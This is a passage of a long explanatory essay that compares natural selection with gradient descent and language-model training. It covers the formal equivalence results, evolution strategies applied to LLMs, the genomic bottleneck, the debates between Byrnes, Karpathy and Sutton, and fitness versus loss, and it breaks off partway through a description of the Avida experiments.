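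The average is over many independent runs from the same starting point. A single run also wanders at random, by about σ in each weight at every trial. The proof uses one network at a time, not a population. In simulations, Whitelam and colleagues still observed the correspondence in both shallow and deep networks when mutations were small but not infinitesimal.

One objection is that selection needn't scale its steps to the slope as plain gradient descent does. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a fixed learning rate, so doubling the slope doubles the step. Under selection, the distance moved also depends on the size of mutations and the strictness of selection. When Whitelam and colleagues kept only changes that did not raise the loss, the average move per trial was σ/√(2π), about 0.4σ, however steep the slope was.

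A defender can reply that engineers often rescale gradient steps too. The optimiser Adam, for example, adjusts the step for each weight using a record of past slopes. But the choice of optimiser affects how fast a network trains and what it ends up like, so it isn't safe to ignore these differences when comparing training with evolution. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because if mutations are tiny and favour no direction, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another in the model, so any average movement has to follow it.

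The noise in stochastic gradient descent also differs from that in mutation, because it comes from the choice of examples. If two weights both respond to pictures of cats, a batch with many cats tends to push them in a related way, whereas independent mutations have no such pattern. One way to reduce this difference is to judge the mutants on a random sample of situations, as happens in nature when one generation meets a drought and the next a flood.

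### Results from population genetics

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from the Gillespie–Orr model, which biologists built for real organisms. In this model, a well-adapted population searches for improvements near its existing genome after its environment changes. The paper's simplified version assumes one copy of each gene per individual, strong selection, and mutations rare enough that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. The resulting algorithm tries random changes to a network's weights, scores each change separately on a batch of data, and keeps the best.

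The step produced by mutation and selection provably approaches that of stochastic gradient descent as the number of mutants goes to infinity. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, the gradient is nonzero, and the steps shrink toward zero.

In a large network, mutation and selection need an enormous number of mutants to approximate a gradient step closely. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random change points within a given angle of the gradient. By this formula, about 6% of random changes to 10 weights point within 60 degrees of the gradient, but only about one in 10⁶⁴ random changes to 1,000 weights does. A large enough finite population would still get arbitrarily close to the gradient step, but with 1,000 weights nobody could try enough mutants.

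Frank's result is broader. He rewrites the Price equation as what he calls the force-metric-bias law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The parameters θ can be traits or weights. The force f is the slope of performance, and the metric M scales the movement in each direction. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise that averages zero. For natural selection, M is the covariance table and f is the slope of the best-fit line relating fitness to traits across the population. As the population becomes less varied, that slope approaches an ordinary gradient. In plain gradient descent M is constant, while Adam adds momentum and a metric that changes during training.

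Frank's law shows exactly where two methods differ, but because it fits nearly every learning algorithm, it can't show that any two behave alike. Frank says the law is not an empirical hypothesis. The philosopher Daniel Grimmer objects that the law classifies optimisers without determining which biological mechanisms could implement them, and that Frank adds the noise term without deriving it from evolution.

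Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, tries to supply what is missing. He assumes a population that reproduces asexually, with mutations drawn from a bell curve and fitness that doesn't depend on how common other types are. He then follows one lineage whose members differ only slightly. To a good approximation, its average genotype φ changes each generation by

Δφ = V ∇ log F + ξ

where F is fitness, V is the variance among the members of the lineage, and ξ is drift. The variance acts as the learning rate. A lineage that starts from one individual has no variance, so selection does nothing in the first generation. Mutation then adds a variance of μ² per generation, and selection acts on μ², then on 2μ², and so on.

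If nothing reduced it, the variance would grow until the approximation failed. Grimmer therefore follows a random part of the lineage at each generation, which lowers the variance but shifts the average at random. He shows that the variance removed must equal the variance of the random shift. For example, keeping the lineage's variance constant requires a shift with variance μ². With noise of the right size, stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving asexual lineage. Adam needs a change to its momentum term to do the same.

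Grimmer's derivation is more faithful to biology than the one by Whitelam and colleagues, whose β comes from the physics of temperature. It also undermines the common idea that evolution is inherently gradient-free. But it concerns what an optimiser can simulate. Ordinary training runs don't include Grimmer's drift term, and the animals that evolved large brains reproduced sexually.

### The cost of searching without a gradient

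Two methods can move in the same average direction at very different speeds. Suppose a network has d weights and the loss is half the squared distance from the optimum:

L = ½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

The slope for each weight is then the weight's own value. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 subtracts that value from every weight and reaches the optimum in one step. One step is enough only because the loss is a perfectly round bowl. Real losses are much steeper in some directions than in others, so engineers take smaller steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes 10% of the remaining distance, and 22 steps remove 90% of the original distance, regardless of the number of weights.

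Now suppose the program adds random numbers with standard deviation σ to all the weights and keeps the result only if the loss falls. Call the remaining distance R. Part of the mutation points towards the optimum and moves the network closer by σg, where g is a random number from a standard bell curve, as likely to be negative as positive. The rest goes sideways. By Pythagoras, the sideways movement takes the network further away by about dσ²/(2R). Progress on one trial is therefore roughly

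σg − dσ²/(2R)

and the program keeps the mutation when this is positive. A larger σ increases the possible gain, but the sideways loss grows with its square. The best compromise is a σ of about 1.22R/d. About 27% of trials then succeed, and the average progress, with failures counted as zero, is about 0.2/d of the remaining distance.

| Weights (d) | Average progress per trial | Trials to remove 90% of the distance | Gradient steps to do the same (learning rate 0.1) |
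|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | about 115 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | about 11,500 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002% | about 11.5 million | 22 |

The figures for 10 weights are rough because the approximation is less accurate when d is small. They also assume that σ is kept at its best value as the distance shrinks. A gradient takes a few times as much computation as the loss alone, but that difference is small compared with the gap between the two methods.

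In this example, the formula for the average move, 0.4σ, is accurate only for mutations so small that they miss out on most of the possible progress. At the best σ, it predicts progress of 0.49/d, more than twice the true figure, because it leaves out the sideways loss.

Evolution works on many mutants at once, which saves time, but if only the best survives, progress grows much more slowly than the number of mutants. In a large network, a million mutants give about sixty times as much progress per generation as a single trial. Averaging the mutants, with the better ones counting more, is far more efficient because the parts of their mutations that don't point toward improvement partly cancel. Progress then grows in proportion to the number of mutants, as long as there are far fewer mutants than network weights.

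Gradient descent supports the feasibility claim because it lets engineers get from one calculation what blind trial would need millions of attempts to find, at least where there is a loss with usable slopes. How much computation evolution used in total is a separate question.

### Where the equivalence fails

Evolution no longer follows the local slope when mutations are large. A mutation that changes a body plan can move a lineage across a valley of low fitness to a higher peak, which a small gradient step cannot do. Most such mutations fail. In the bowl above, with many weights, mutations five times the best size succeed only about once in 900 trials.

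The two processes also behave differently where the fitness landscape is flat. Grimmer imagines a maze in which every position in the corridors is equally fit and touching a wall is fatal. Gradient descent started in the middle of a corridor would stay there, because the slope is zero. A population would spread along the corridors by mutation until some of its members found the exit.

Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, has no counterpart in plain gradient descent. Suppose two helpful mutations arise in different individuals. If the population reproduces asexually, their descendants compete, and one mutation may disappear unless it arises again in the winning line. Sexual reproduction allows a child to inherit both. Recombination can also do harm by separating two genes that help only when they occur together, if an individual that carries them mates with one that lacks them.

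Evolution with recombination can still resemble a gradient step if every mutation has a tiny effect and the effects add up. Each mutation then spreads or disappears according to its own effect, and those that spread increase fitness on average. Recombination can destroy the resemblance when the value of one gene depends on which others are present, which is common in living things.

Drift is change caused by chance differences in who survives and breeds. Kucharavy and colleagues give the example of a forest fire that kills the only deer with a mutation that helps it digest grass better. The effect of drift depends on population size. A standard formula for organisms with one copy of each gene gives the chance that a new mutation eventually spreads to the whole population. In a population of 10, that chance is about 10.9% for a mutation that raises fitness by 1%, 10% for one with no effect,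 and 9.1% for one that lowers fitness by 1%, so selection barely makes a difference.

In a population of 10,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% has about a 2% chance of spreading to the whole population, compared with 0.01% for a neutral mutation and practically zero for a harmful one. In small populations, random chance can hide the fitness gradient almost completely. The theorem of Kucharavy and colleagues therefore requires strong selection, meaning that the population size times the fitness advantage is much larger than 1. For the helpful mutation, this product is 100 in a population of 10,000 but only 0.1 in a population of 10.

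Finally, an organism's fitness often depends on its rivals. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light and leaves more seeds, so height spreads. Once all the trees are taller, each gets about as much light as before but has used more energy growing wood. Selection favoured taller trees at every stage, yet the forest as a whole may produce fewer seeds. The derivations by Whitelam and by Grimmer exclude cases like this because they require a fitness surface that doesn't change in response to the population. Next-token prediction fits that requirement better, since a model's loss on a page of text doesn't depend on how well other models do. Training a system against copies of itself is more like the tree example, because its results depend on its opponents. This comparison leaves open whether evolution has an objective in the sense that training has a loss.

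Under their assumptions, the results show that selection and gradient descent are both methods of local improvement, but not that they reach the same endpoint. The endpoint also depends on the starting point, the shape of the surface and the noise, all of which can differ between two methods that share an average direction.

### Language models trained by evolution strategies

Engineers can now test this on language models by training the same model both ways. Evolution strategies are a family of algorithms from the 1970s that improve a system by trying random variations. The version now common for language models needs no backpropagation. It makes copies of the model, adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original weights by an average of the noise, counting copies that scored above the mean positively and those below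 it negatively.

Researchers had long assumed that evolution strategies would be hopeless for models with billions of weights. Earlier work used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights at most. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every weight in models with up to eight billion weights, using a population of only 30. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

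A Qwen model with three billion weights solved 10.0% of the puzzles before training with evolution strategies and 60.5% after it. The best result from gradient-based reinforcement learning was 32.5%. The gap was much narrower on a small Llama model, where evolution strategies reached 16.8% and reinforcement learning reached 14.5%. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement-learning run but used one fixed group of settings for evolution strategies, which makes the result more impressive. However, they compared accuracy on only one kind of puzzle.

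A population of 30 can work, probably because the number of trials grows only with the number of directions in which the loss curves. The calculation above used the number of weights for d, which can be much larger. If a million weights affect the loss through just 50 directions, random movement in all the others doesn't affect the loss, and progress per trial is about 0.2/50. A model that has already learned from a huge amount of text may need to change in only a few directions to do better at one puzzle. Gillespie and Orr made a similar assumption about organisms, whose search for improvements starts from a genome that already works well. The success of these methods in late training therefore doesn't show that they could build the model from scratch with little computation.

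*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) provides some evidence on earlier training too. It introduces a method called EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each table of weights from two much thinner tables, so the computer handles far fewer random numbers. The paper reports a next-token test loss of 3.40 bits per byte for EGGROLL, against 3.58 for backpropagation. (A byte is roughly one letter of English text.) Both losses are high, since guessing from letter frequencies alone scores roughly 4 bits per letter, and the result is a long way from training a capable language model.

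A later analysis, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), calculates how much sampling variance the shortcut adds. With ordinary noise, the variance for an m by n table of weights grows in proportion to mn + 1. The thinnest version of EGGROLL adds 2(m + n + 1) to that. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, this is about 4,000 on top of a million, or 0.4%. The variance still grows with the number of weights, which is the same difficulty as in the bowl.

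In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared what evolution strategies and GRPO do to a model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model gives several answers to a question and a gradient step makes the better ones more likely. They trained a Qwen model with four billion weights on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 rounds, evolution strategies scored slightly higher on every task, for example 78.6% against 74.5% on Countdown and 76.5% against 74.9% on chemistry. After 100 rounds they were behind on chemistry, at 68.1%. These gaps are much smaller than most of those Qiu and colleagues found.

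Evolution strategies moved the model's weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. They changed nearly all of the weights, whereas GRPO left about 88% almost untouched.

Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. In directions that don't affect the task, the noise doesn't average out to exactly zero, and the remainders accumulate. The squared distance should then be α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of rounds and N the population. For α = 0.00075, four billion weights, 100 rounds and a population of 30, the predicted distance is about 87, and they measured 87.28 after the first task. After four tasks, the predicted and measured distances were both 173. Nearly all the movement was therefore drift, and a much smaller part was useful.

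Blending the two trained models' weights in various proportions still produced models that performed about as well as the originals, so both methods had stayed in the same broad region of low loss.

Their side effects differed, however. After training on all four tasks in turn, the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also examines how models degrade under this kind of training, and criticises Qiu and colleagues for not studying it thoroughly. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the distance a model moves has not yet been shown to predict forgetting, let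 alone cause it, so the long random walk may not explain the lost knowledge.

Evolution strategies are only loosely biological. No species replaces its members each generation with copies of one weighted average genome, and these models started from weights that gradient descent had already trained. Evolution strategies are still a useful check on the resemblance claim. The two methods both follow the slope on average, and they reached similar scores when they started from the same model and trained on the same tasks, but they had different effects on abilities that neither was training. The mathematics that selection and gradient descent share is therefore not enough to support a prediction about what a trained system will be like outside its training tasks.

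## Which part of machine learning corresponds to evolution

Selection and gradient descent can follow the same slope, but training could correspond to childhood rather than evolution, because a child's brain also changes through many small adjustments. Writers who compare evolution with machine learning disagree about what training corresponds to, and their proposals fall into three groups.

| | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of the genome | Counterpart of a lifetime of learning |
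|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | Gradient descent on the training data | The trained weights | What the model picks up from its prompt |
| Training as a lifetime | Engineers designing and testing software | The code that builds and trains the network | Gradient descent on the training data |
| A mixture | A search for good starting weights and learning rules, or the first stage of training | The starting weights and the learning rule | Whatever training or use comes afterwards |

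A newly trained model corresponds to a newborn if training is evolution, and to an adult if training is a lifetime. Scott Alexander's version of the analogy puts AI companies in evolution's place and treats training as a lifetime. The choice also affects what we can infer from evolution about the goals of trained systems.

### Training as evolution

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman starts with how training differs from human learning. A model is trained and then used, while people learn all the time. It is trained on several orders of magnitude more text than a person could ever read. Teaching it a skill by further training takes a large set of examples, whereas a person may need only an explanation. Training on one skill can also ruin another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

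Buckman thinks these differences make sense if training corresponds to evolution and human learning corresponds to in-context learning, the learning a model does within a prompt. For example, a user might explain in a prompt that a "dax" is a cup without a handle, then ask whether a dax of boiling tea would be comfortable to hold. The model can use the definition immediately, without any change to its weights, but the definition won't be available to it in a new conversation.

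In linguistics, Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also compare training to the evolution of the species. They are replying to researchers who argue that because language models learn grammar from text, children could also learn it without any inborn knowledge of language. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro say that because training is like evolution, we can't learn from its success how children acquire grammar. They cite an estimate from ChatGPT that a person would have to read continuously for about 2,855 years to get through GPT-3's training text.

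If this view is right, and training gives a model something like the language ability people are born with, the model should pick up an unfamiliar human language from fairly little data. It should also have as much trouble as people do with an artificial language that breaks the rules common to all human languages.

But they also call the network's architecture a "digital genome", because it limits what the model can learn. Engineers choose the architecture, and it usually stays fixed during training. This is hard to reconcile with comparing training to evolution, because evolution changes the genome.

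In-context learning may also be too brief to correspond to a lifetime. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, likened knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the contents of the prompt to working memory. He did so in *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. On his comparison, the weights and the prompt both correspond to memory within a single lifetime.

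Patel added figures for Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its weights can store about 0.07 bits per training token, while each token in a prompt takes up about 320 kilobytes of temporary memory, 35 million times as much. This ratio measures storage, so it exaggerates the difference in what the model learns. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes only 17 bits, and most of the 320 kilobytes must be derived from information already in the prompt. Still, the figures help explain why a model can quote a chapter in its prompt far more accurately than one it saw in training.

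### Training as a lifetime

The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) compares the genome with code in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do the full range of human thinking.) If the code is for a program that learns to play Pac-Man, then in his comparison the human genome corresponds to the code for training and running the player, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and an adult corresponds to the trained player. Evolution corresponds to the engineers who wrote the code.

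*Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), a forum question by CuriousApe11, argues that the simplicity of natural selection is weak evidence that something as simple as gradient descent is enough to produce intelligence. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its starting state and the rules by which experience changes it. In machine learning, engineers choose all of these, and gradient descent is just the rule for change. It therefore corresponds to the learning rule that evolution found, which could be very complicated.

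Byrnes rejects what he calls the evolution analogy for AGI development, which he defines by three ingredients:

1. **Outer and inner.** People write and run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, that searches automatically for an inner algorithm, the trained model.
2. **Outer as lead designer.** The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, and people don't understand how the result works. Merely tuning a few settings in a program that people designed doesn't count.
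3. **Inner as AGI.** The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself. It can answer a hard question without the outer algorithm running, just as a person can answer one without first having descendants.

He expected AGI to have two of these ingredients at most. Five years later, his arguments have had mixed success.

One argument was that people have always invented learning algorithms. Automated search is good for producing programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but rest on a few simple principles, so people can design them. People designed gradient descent and the transformer, the network design behind most language models, but nobody designed in-context learning, which emerged from training. Karpathy described research in which a network learned to fit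 a line to the points in its prompt, and the researchers found signs of something like gradient descent inside it. He wasn't sure whether large models work this way.

Byrnes addressed this exception in an update to the post. He accepted that GPT-3 is a learning algorithm in a sense, but excluded it because he didn't think its kind of learning would be enough for AGI. One of his reasons was that a model can only take in a prompt of limited length. He may be right, but excluding GPT-3 makes his historical pattern less persuasive, since the pattern no longer covers the most relevant case.

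Byrnes's argument about slow feedback has held up better. He guessed that if every trial had to start with a learner that knew nothing and let it build up an understanding of the world, as in human evolution, each trial would take at least weeks. Programmers wouldn't wait through thousands of trials while an automatic search made small changes, so they would study the results and improve the algorithm by hand. Developers of large models do work roughly like this, trying out changes on small models before an expensive run.

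Byrnes also considered whether the outer algorithm might produce a model that already contains a great deal of knowledge and can keep learning by itself. He called this possibility the weakest link in this part of his case. He doubted it because learning an answer is less useful when the model already contains it. Gradient descent and the model would also both have to be able to build up knowledge, so the central problem of AGI would have to be solved twice.

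Text prediction rewards both knowledge and learning, because no amount of prior knowledge makes a new document fully predictable. If a novel names the heroine's brother on page 1 and mentions him again on page 50, a model that has never seen the novel has to learn the name from the prompt to predict it. Byrnes's worry is still partly justified. Karpathy thinks that models rely too much on what they have memorised, and he would like to remove much of that knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving ability.

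Byrnes's last argument was that if a network needs to sort a list, gradient descent has to build the sorting procedure out of matrix multiplications, which could be far slower than ordinary code. Nobody has built a hand-designed system to compare with today's models, so the size of this slowdown is unknown. Models can now avoid part of it by writing and running ordinary code.

Today's language models combine most of the features that Byrnes thought would not occur together: gradient descent does the detailed design, researchers struggle to understand the result, and the weights stay fixed during use. People disagree about whether any of these models is an AGI. Byrnes also wrote that if successors to GPT-3 did reach AGI, he would expect their weights to keep changing during use. Karpathy gave him some support in 2025 by listing continual learning among the abilities that AI agents lacked,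 since one can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember.

### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to store, so the whole genome can hold at most about 0.8 gigabytes. Patel's figure of three gigabytes comes from storing each letter as a byte. Byrnes compares the genome's capacity with the more than 100 trillion synapses, or connections between neurons, in the neocortex. Storing one bit for each synapse would take 12,500 gigabytes, about 16,000 times what fits in the genome.

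The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argued that the genome of an animal with a large brain can't list every connection in that brain and must instead encode rules for wiring it. A single short rule, such as connecting cells of one type to nearby cells of another, can govern billions of synapses. A roundworm has only 302 neurons and several thousand connections, so its genome has ample room to list every connection.

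Zador thought wiring rules could give an animal working abilities at birth, along with biases that make some things much easier to learn than others. Karpathy's example is a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth, far too soon to have learned how by trial and error.

Byrnes uses the bottleneck to argue that people learn almost everything they know during their lives. He later added a correction that the number of synapses doesn't measure stored information, because 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He thinks his conclusion still holds on very conservative assumptions.

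The bottleneck is evidence against treating a model's weights as the counterpart of the genome. At two bytes each, the 70 billion weights of Llama 3 take up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times the maximum for human DNA. Gradient descent also sets each weight directly, while evolution could change the brain only by changing the genetic instructions for growing it. Buckman raises a version of this objection himself, and adds that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a baby. A commenter on his essay replied that the "real" model inside the weights is probably much smaller, but nobody has shown that it would fit in a genome.

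### Evolution and learning as two loops

In the third group of proposals, evolution corresponds to the search for a system that learns well. Two researchers tried this on small neural networks in 2026. In each generation, they briefly trained every network by gradient descent and then scored it. They bred from the best networks by copying their weights from before training and adding random noise. Offspring therefore inherited a starting point but nothing their parents had learned, as in ordinary biological inheritance.

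One task was to link items with their attributes, such as a canary with flying and singing. Networks with ordinary random starting weights needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to exceed 99% accuracy. After 4,000 generations of evolution, networks needed 148. Before training, though, the evolved networks were no better at the task than networks at the start of evolution. Evolution didn't improve untrained performance in a pole-balancing task either. Before training, evolved networks kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 time steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with 6.9 for ordinary networks.

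So selection can improve how fast a network learns without improving what it can do at the start. The experiment doesn't show that evolution produces a general learner, because the networks evolved on the same small task that they later learned. It also had no genomic bottleneck, since offspring inherited every weight. With 100 networks in each generation and 100 training passes for each network, evolution used about 40 million passes to save fewer than 1,500.

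Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, gives a formula for what selection would favour in a setup like this. He assumes that a young animal risks death every time it fails at a task. Its fitness F is its chance of surviving childhood, so

log F = L(θ₀) + L(θ₁) + … + L(θ_N)

where θₙ stands for its weights after n steps of learning and L is the logarithm of its chance of surviving that step. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the chances. Suppose one animal learns superbly but starts badly, with survival chances of 50%, 90% and 99% at three stages. Its overall chance is about 45%. Another starts at 80% and improves only to 85% and then 90%, but its overall chance is 61%. Selection favours the second animal, although the first ends up more competent. A newborn zebra has to be good at running almost immediately, while a human infant,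 whose parents protect it, can afford to start badly.

Grimmer also estimates how many words humans were exposed to as they evolved. At 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, an unbroken line of parents and children would have taken in 730 billion words, while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens. The comparison is suggestive, but gradient descent computes a correction from every token. Selection acted over about 4,000 generations in that time, and words could influence it only through how many children people had.

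Karpathy calls pretraining, the first stage of training on text, "crappy evolution", because it provides a starting point for reinforcement learning. Patel objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy called the point subtle and said that during pretraining a model both memorises facts and develops the internal machinery for in-context learning and problem-solving.

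If Karpathy is right, whether pretraining is more like evolution or childhood depends on the question. In-context learning is an ability to learn that came out of a blind search, so evolution is the better match for explaining how such abilities arise. But a model also learns facts, such as that Paris is in France, and childhood is a better match for explaining how, because the human genome doesn't contain such facts.

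### One general learner or many specialised programs

In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) argued that evolution gave the brain a large collection of specialised programs, each with its own subject, such as spatial relations, facial expressions or contagion. According to his iron law, a program that makes someone intelligent about one thing makes them stupid about others. He concluded that no master algorithm for general intelligence exists to be discovered, and that adding transistors won't make intelligence appear. A brain also needs ways to settle conflicts between its programs. Tooby gave the example of being halfway up a cliff, when his fear of falling conflicted with his need to keep moving to safety.

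Others think evolution mainly supplied a powerful way of learning. Byrnes takes this view in his answer to CuriousApe11, and names Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as people who consider learning within a lifetime less important. He still divides the brain into a general learning system in the neocortex and separate systems that supply rewards and handle other jobs, and he expects AGI to need several kinds of module too.

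If Tooby is right, engineers would have to reproduce many programs that evolution accumulated over millions of years, whereas they would have much less to find if there is one general learner. The genomic bottleneck is some evidence for the general learner, because detailed programs take up space in the genome, but 0.8 gigabytes is enough for many compact ones.

Language models are evidence against the strong form of Tooby's claim. Much of their progress came from making similar networks larger, and Karpathy points out that the transformer can learn from text, audio or video. He compares it to a piece of cortical tissue because the cortex is also very adaptable. But a trained model can contain many specialised mechanisms, such as the one that counts characters to predict a line break. Intelligence may consist of many programs, as Tooby claimed, without people having to engineer them separately.

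Karpathy also suggests that evolution might have supplied both built-in behaviour and the ability to learn because they suit different environments. Selection can build in the right behaviour when the environment is predictable, as in the zebra, but if the environment changes too fast for that, an animal does better if it can work out what to do during its own life.

### Learning from what people wrote

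Evolution had no minds to copy, but language models train on text by people who could already think. Some critics say that the models therefore copy intelligence. The best-known is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who gave his reasons in another interview with Patel in September 2025, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*.

Sutton said that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, but don't have one themselves. They can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. In ordinary use, a language model gets no signal that its answer was wrong, and an unexpected reply doesn't change it. Sutton wants systems that act and learn from what happens. No animal, he said, gets labelled examples of the right thing to do, and squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the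 way to understanding human intelligence.

His examples concern learning within a lifetime, and Karpathy objects that they leave out what came before it. A squirrel starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train models on human writing to give them a comparable head start. Karpathy agrees that the resulting models differ from animal brains. In his post *Animals vs. Ghosts*, which lnebres quotes in *speaking with ghosts*, he calls today's models ghosts, "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". He thinks they could become more like animals over time.

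Patel defended imitation by pointing out that people depend on it too. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that no one could work it out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example but regarded such learning as a small addition to trial and error.

A stronger defence is that imitation makes learning from experience possible. At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an early project in which agents were supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. They pressed keys more or less at random and earned rewards so rarely that they had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, and these agents succeed often enough to learn from the rewards. Patel also mentioned models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton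 replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions but has to discover how the physical world behaves.

Sutton's deeper worry is that methods built on human knowledge do well at first and then lose to methods that can keep improving with more computation and experience. Patel answered in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that fossil fuels aren't renewable either, but using them did not lead civilisation to a dead end. In his view, human text could likewise be useful early on, even if later systems learn mostly from experience.

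A system that learned from other minds can still be intelligent, just as a student who learns physics from textbooks can understand physics. But because language models learn from human writing, their success isn't evidence that engineers could have produced intelligence from scratch, as evolution did. The claim that engineers can feasibly build intelligence doesn't require them to start from scratch, since their resources include an enormous amount of writing.

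This head start includes culture as well as individual thought. In his conversation with Karpathy, Patel recalled an argument by the AI researcher Quintin Pope. People had modern brains by about 60,000 years ago but took some 50,000 more years to develop agriculture, because they first had to build up knowledge across generations. Language models get the results of that process in their training data. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that the rise of human abilities is a bad analogy for AI training, for reasons specific to evolution. Karpathy only partly agreed about culture. He said models receive human culture but have no equivalent of their own, such as books that one model writes for others to read.

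Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people. An agent that reached human-level intelligence this way, without human text, would come much closer to repeating what evolution did, though people would still have written its learning algorithm.

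## Explicit objectives and reproductive success

Engineers specify what a network should get better at before training starts, whereas evolution has no goal. Critics of the comparison often point to this difference, but it could either help or hinder training. An explicit objective might make training more powerful by directing the search away from outcomes like oak trees and bacteria. Or evolution may have reached human intelligence partly because it had no target, and a search aimed directly at intelligence might fail.

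The possibility claim holds whether or not the process has an explicit objective, since it's hard to see why minimizing a loss would stop a mindless process from producing intelligence. The difference between an explicit objective and reproductive success matters more for the feasibility claim, which depends on how good the engineers' search is.

### Fitness and loss

Fitness is defined by expected offspring, which excludes luck, so a beetle that dies under a falling branch is no less fit for it. Fitness is also relative to rivals, so it can fall even when the animals leave as many young as before. When 10% of the beetles were brown, the relative fitness of brown was 1.43. After ten rounds of breeding, 86% were brown and the average beetle left 2.86 young. The relative fitness of brown was then only 1.05, though each brown beetle still left three young. The average relative fitness of a whole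 population is always 1, so it can't measure progress.

Fitness also depends on the environment, so a beetle's fitness can change even if the beetle does not. Neither the genome nor anything else in nature stores a fitness value. Biologists calculate it by counting offspring.

The loss in next-token prediction differs in each respect. Engineers write the formula into the training program, and the computer evaluates it at every step. The result doesn't depend on other models, so engineers can compare this year's loss with last year's if they keep the same test text.

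Rewards for verified answers fall in between. A program checks each answer, for instance by running tests on code that a model wrote, and the standard for each problem stays fixed. But GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method compared with evolution strategies earlier, gives each attempt credit relative to the average score of the model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and each scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two pass, the average is 0.25 and each success gets a credit of 0.75, before any rescaling. If six pass, each success gets 0.25, and if all eight pass, each gets 0. A correct answer therefore earns less credit as correct answers become more common, much as being brown lost value among the beetles as it spread.

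Self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, is even closer to natural selection. A chess program that plays its latest copy wins about as often as it loses, however strong it becomes. But the rules of chess stay the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce an AI that can write poetry and invent mathematics.

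Competing against opponents that keep improving doesn't guarantee progress. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) describe three ways in which these contests stall. The competitors can settle at a mediocre level, or they can cycle through the same strategies, like rock-paper-scissors players who always switch to whatever beats the last move. One side can also get so far ahead that the other learns nothing from losing.

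### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much a complex ability depends on rewards for simpler ones. The experiments used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program 50 instructions long, which could reproduce but not perform any logic functions. Every new program replaced an existing one, so the population stayed the same size.

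A program ran faster, and so reproduced faster, if it performed logic functions on strings of 0s and 1s. The hardest of the nine functions, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. For 1100 and 1010, the answer is 1001. The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, and had to use it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. The easiest functions doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

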